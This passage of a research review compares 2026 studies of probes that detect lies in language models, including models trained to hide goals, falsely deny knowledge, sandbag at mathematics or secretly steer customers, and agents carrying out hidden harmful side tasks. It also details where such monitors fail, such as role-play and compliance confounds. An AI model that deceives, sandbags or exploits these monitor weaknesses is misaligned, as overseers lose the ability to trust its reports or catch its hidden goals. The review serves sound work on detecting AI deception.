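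The correction matters most when the probe doesn't flag a reply. If the probe catches 96% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, an unflagged reply has a likelihood ratio of 0.04 / 0.99, or about 0.04, which lowers the probability of a lie from 50% to 4%. If it catches only 73.2% of lies, the ratio is 0.27 and the probability falls only to 21%. Where lies are rare, most flags are false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, a probe with the corrected catch rate flags about 73 of them along with 999 honest replies, so only 7% of its flags are right.

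A probe with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts produced by Gemini. It had no access to Gemini itself, so it must have detected something in the text.

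### Whose belief makes a statement a lie

On the usual definition, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may have come to believe this, or it may have only learned a reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. Researchers therefore need evidence about what a model believes before they can label its statement a lie.

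Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a search.
- The model says it when the researchers remove whatever pressure it was under to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

Labels based on such evidence can still be wrong. One part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies, puts models under pressure not to reveal dangerous knowledge. It counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered correctly when the question seemed harmless. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key on 34% of the supposed lies, so some of them may have been correct answers.

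Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive or conceal something, including the password-locked ones. They found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models that mention a hidden belief in their private reasoning and deny it in their answers. For example, one used feminine word endings when translating a user's message into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender.

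On these models, a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.52, barely above chance, compared with 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the cut-off. Cooney and colleagues' own probe reads the activations while the model answers the question "Did you lie?" Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours the language model because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed what the tested model believed.

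Researchers' test sets leave out lies that no current method can detect. This is hard to avoid, because researchers need some way to detect a lie before they can prove that the model is lying.

Role-play adds another difficulty. Suppose a user asks a model to play a flat-earther, and the model says that the Earth is flat. The statement is sincere if we judge it by the character's beliefs, but a lie if we judge it by the beliefs the model expresses as an ordinary assistant.

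### Both answers under the same prompt

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use the assistant's belief. They put 1,486 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, which gives 8,916 responses. Five of the characters are types of people who exist today, such as a conspiracy theorist. Five are fictional, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. The prompts described the character without saying how to answer. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character, and one of them checked the responses by hand.

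In this form, all the true answers follow the assistant prompt and all the false ones follow a character prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting role-play. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist's prompt precedes both the answer that the 1969 Moon landing was real and the answer that it was staged, and the probe has to tell them apart.

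They tested a new probe and eight earlier ones, one of which had two versions. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive cases. The last three columns give results from separate tests of what the probes respond to instead of truth.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
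| True and false statements, as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions (an earlier method) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
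| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When both answers followed the same prompt, the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt hardly changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. The prompts in its training data did not reveal the label, so these results fit the explanation that the failing probes relied on the prompt.

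The drop might also have come from making the model process an answer it would not have written. To check this, the researchers put both answers under the *assistant* prompt. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.819 there and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, so inserted text alone does not explain the failures.

### Three things that usually go with truth

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the probes were following something that usually accompanies truth but accompanies falsehood under a character prompt. They built a test for each of three candidates:

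- **Likelihood.** Models usually give true answers a higher probability. With separate prompts, the true answer was the more probable one in 83% of pairs. In the test, the model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. By the last question, the wrong answer is always the more probable one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character called Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but it does not tell the model to agree with her. The true answer contradicts Nora and the false one agrees with her.
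- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on Llama, meaning they ranked most answers the wrong way round. The remaining probe scored 0.956, but it had ranked most answers the wrong way round when the prompts were separate. These probes may respond to truth but give more weight to compliance, just as the review probe gave more weight to food than to service.

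The new probe was trained on the same kind of true and false statements as the chat version in the table, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, a prompt might say to answer "No" to everything and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as honest, although it is the less probable answer and breaks the instruction. Perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising. The probe's score of 0.976 under the shared character prompt is better evidence, because its training data included no such characters. The chat version, trained without the added questions, scored 0.885. The new probe was less reliable on Gemma 3, where it averaged 0.900 and fell to 0.693 for a British wizard from the world of Harry Potter.

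The results on Gemma 4 show the limits of testing for known confounders. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on the tests for likelihood and persona belief and 0.990 on the test for compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Its output depended on something that none of the three tests had isolated. Perhaps the model answered the follow-up question in character, since a flat-earther who had just called the Earth round might well admit to lying.

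### How the definition changes the verdict

Suppose lies were defined by the character's belief instead of the assistant's. Under the shared prompt, the true answer would then be the lie, so every label would flip and every AUROC would become one minus its old value. The new probe would fall from 0.976 to 0.024, and the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 would rise from 0.171 to 0.829. With separate prompts there would be no lies, because both the assistant and the character say what they believe.

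Von Klinski and colleagues chose the assistant's belief for safety reasons, because a false statement can harm a user whether or not the model is playing a part. That choice suits a monitor meant to catch falsehoods. Such a monitor would be less useful to a developer looking for models that secretly deceive people, because it would also flag innocent fiction.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead label role-play as non-deceptive. They tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on replies that contain or repeat falsehoods with no intent to deceive, and counted every flag as a false alarm.

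| Reply | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", or an actor reciting a lie | 87% to 100% |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 4% for the probe trained on instructions, 96% for the one trained on role-play |
| A visiting alien's remarks, or a translation or paraphrase of a lie | Below 36% |

The verdict on the peasant case depends heavily on the definition. Gupta and colleagues count the 96% as a failure, while von Klinski and colleagues would count each flag on a false statement as a success.

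The other rows bear on the original doubt about text that merely concerns deception. An actor's recital and a translation both repeat someone else's lie, but only the recital reliably triggered the probes, so a lie in the text cannot be the whole explanation. The probes may react to speaking in character. The comparison is imperfect because the paraphrases and translations also included harmless comments, which may have lowered their average scores. The alien's low scores may partly reflect true statements, since one of its published remarks, that Russia is the largest country on Earth, is true.

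### When truth and the expected answer share a label

Even a probe that passes every ordinary test may have learned the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest, the true value and the answer the game requires are the same in every example. The training data therefore cannot show which of them the probe has learned. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the required answer.

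Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations could still decode the truth from the last layer's activations in rival conversations, with an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on the same activations, which a researcher could easily have misread as evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

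Testing the probe on new ally conversations would not have revealed the problem. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The better probe had about twice as many training examples, so mixing the conversations may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may only have detected a stored copy of it. When the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, probes could still recover it from the later layers in some set-ups, but no model in those tests lied reliably. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught it lying.

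### Lies that look exactly like honest answers

A probe adds something to reading the transcript only if it works when a lie and an honest reply look the same. Another part of Liars' Bench makes it possible to test this. It asks dangerous questions that a model has shown it can answer, and the model often claims not to know. Of 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B, 125 are such denials. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that just checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking inside the model, detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916.

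They then compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. Their main directions for deception, built from models playing honest and deceptive characters, did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen, though one of them did better on Mistral.

Al Zami and colleagues found a direction that worked better. They took questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could answer, inserted the same denial of knowing the answer after each, and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. The resulting direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. It probably detects whether the model knows the answer, which is enough to expose a false claim of ignorance but not most other lies.

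Hollinsworth and colleagues make the strongest case for probes. They trained probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 conversations in which the text shows whether the model's statement is false. For example, the model might misreport the result of a search that appears earlier in the conversation. They also used more complex probes, which combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

They first tested these probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a harmful side task in secret. In the SHADE-Arena environments, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider when the cut-off allowed 1% false alarms. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe's detection rate for steps after the side task had begun was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the main text monitor's. The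 researchers set each cut-off on the same data they tested it on, so all of these detection rates may be somewhat optimistic.

They then tested whether the probes could detect lies that the text does not reveal, using eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. In one test, two models each denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. They also tested whether the probes could distinguish denials of a model's own goal from denials of other goals. The AUROCs were 0.904 to 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with hidden beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics.

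This is a large improvement on Cooney and colleagues' results for much the same models, but a simpler method did about as well as the probe on hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. So the model's output probabilities often revealed these lies, even though the transcript did not.

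Two of the exceptions raise the question of belief again. One model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt described a free user, it caught only 2% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona facing free users does not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, the probe may be right about that persona, but an auditor posing as a free user would still miss the goal.

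They explain the low score on the mathematics model similarly, arguing that it may not believe it has the goal when they ask. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which supports this explanation. However, they had kept only denials whose reasoning another model had judged deceptive, which is some evidence that the mathematics model knew it had the goal. If researchers can relabel missed lies as honest after seeing the scores, almost any lie detector will look accurate.

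In another test, Chinese models gave false answers to politically sensitive questions. The probes' AUROCs were at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers by reading them, so a reader with the right knowledge could have caught these lies too. The test is still relevant to a developer whose only text monitors are censored in the same way.

### Whether better training data is enough

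Several of these failures disappeared when researchers changed the training data. Training on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly fixed the compliance problem, and adding conversations with rivals fixed Jayabahu's. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the probes kept improving on SHADE-Arena as they were trained on more of FIBS, with no sign of levelling off.

Natarajan and colleagues argue for matching the probe to the kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the set of facts. On one test, in which models deny facts they know, probes trained with the standard instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, while those trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697.

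| Choice of instructions | Average AUROC over ten tests |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.689 |
| Best single choice, made on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best choice for each test, made after seeing the results | 0.797 |

The score in the last row is probably higher than a developer could expect, because the best of many probes was picked using the test data, so its score partly reflects luck. Natarajan and colleagues report that matched probes often beat the standard one on synthetic data when the kind of deception was known in advance, but a developer may not know how a model will deceive. When Cooney and colleagues trained probes on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data to detect many kinds of prompted lie, the median balanced accuracy over 31 models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

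### What the two sides still dispute

Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend that developers monitor any potentially risky model with probes now. Cooney and colleagues doubt that current lie detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes, though they think the detectors may still be useful alongside other methods. These positions are compatible, because a monitor can be useful even if it detects something that only tends to accompany lying, as long as the link holds in real use. A claim that a model has no hidden goal needs much more support, because it relies on the probe not flagging the model's denial as a lie.

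They disagree more directly about how far the existing results apply to new settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect probes trained on larger and more varied datasets to generalize, and their results on hidden goals support this. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that many confounders remain undiscovered, which the Gemma 4 result supports. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models to evade the detectors, so their results may understate how hard it would be to catch a model that had learned to evade them.

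Running the FIBS probes on the shared character prompts would test both views on the same data. The researchers would need to decide beforehand whose belief counts or report scores under both definitions.
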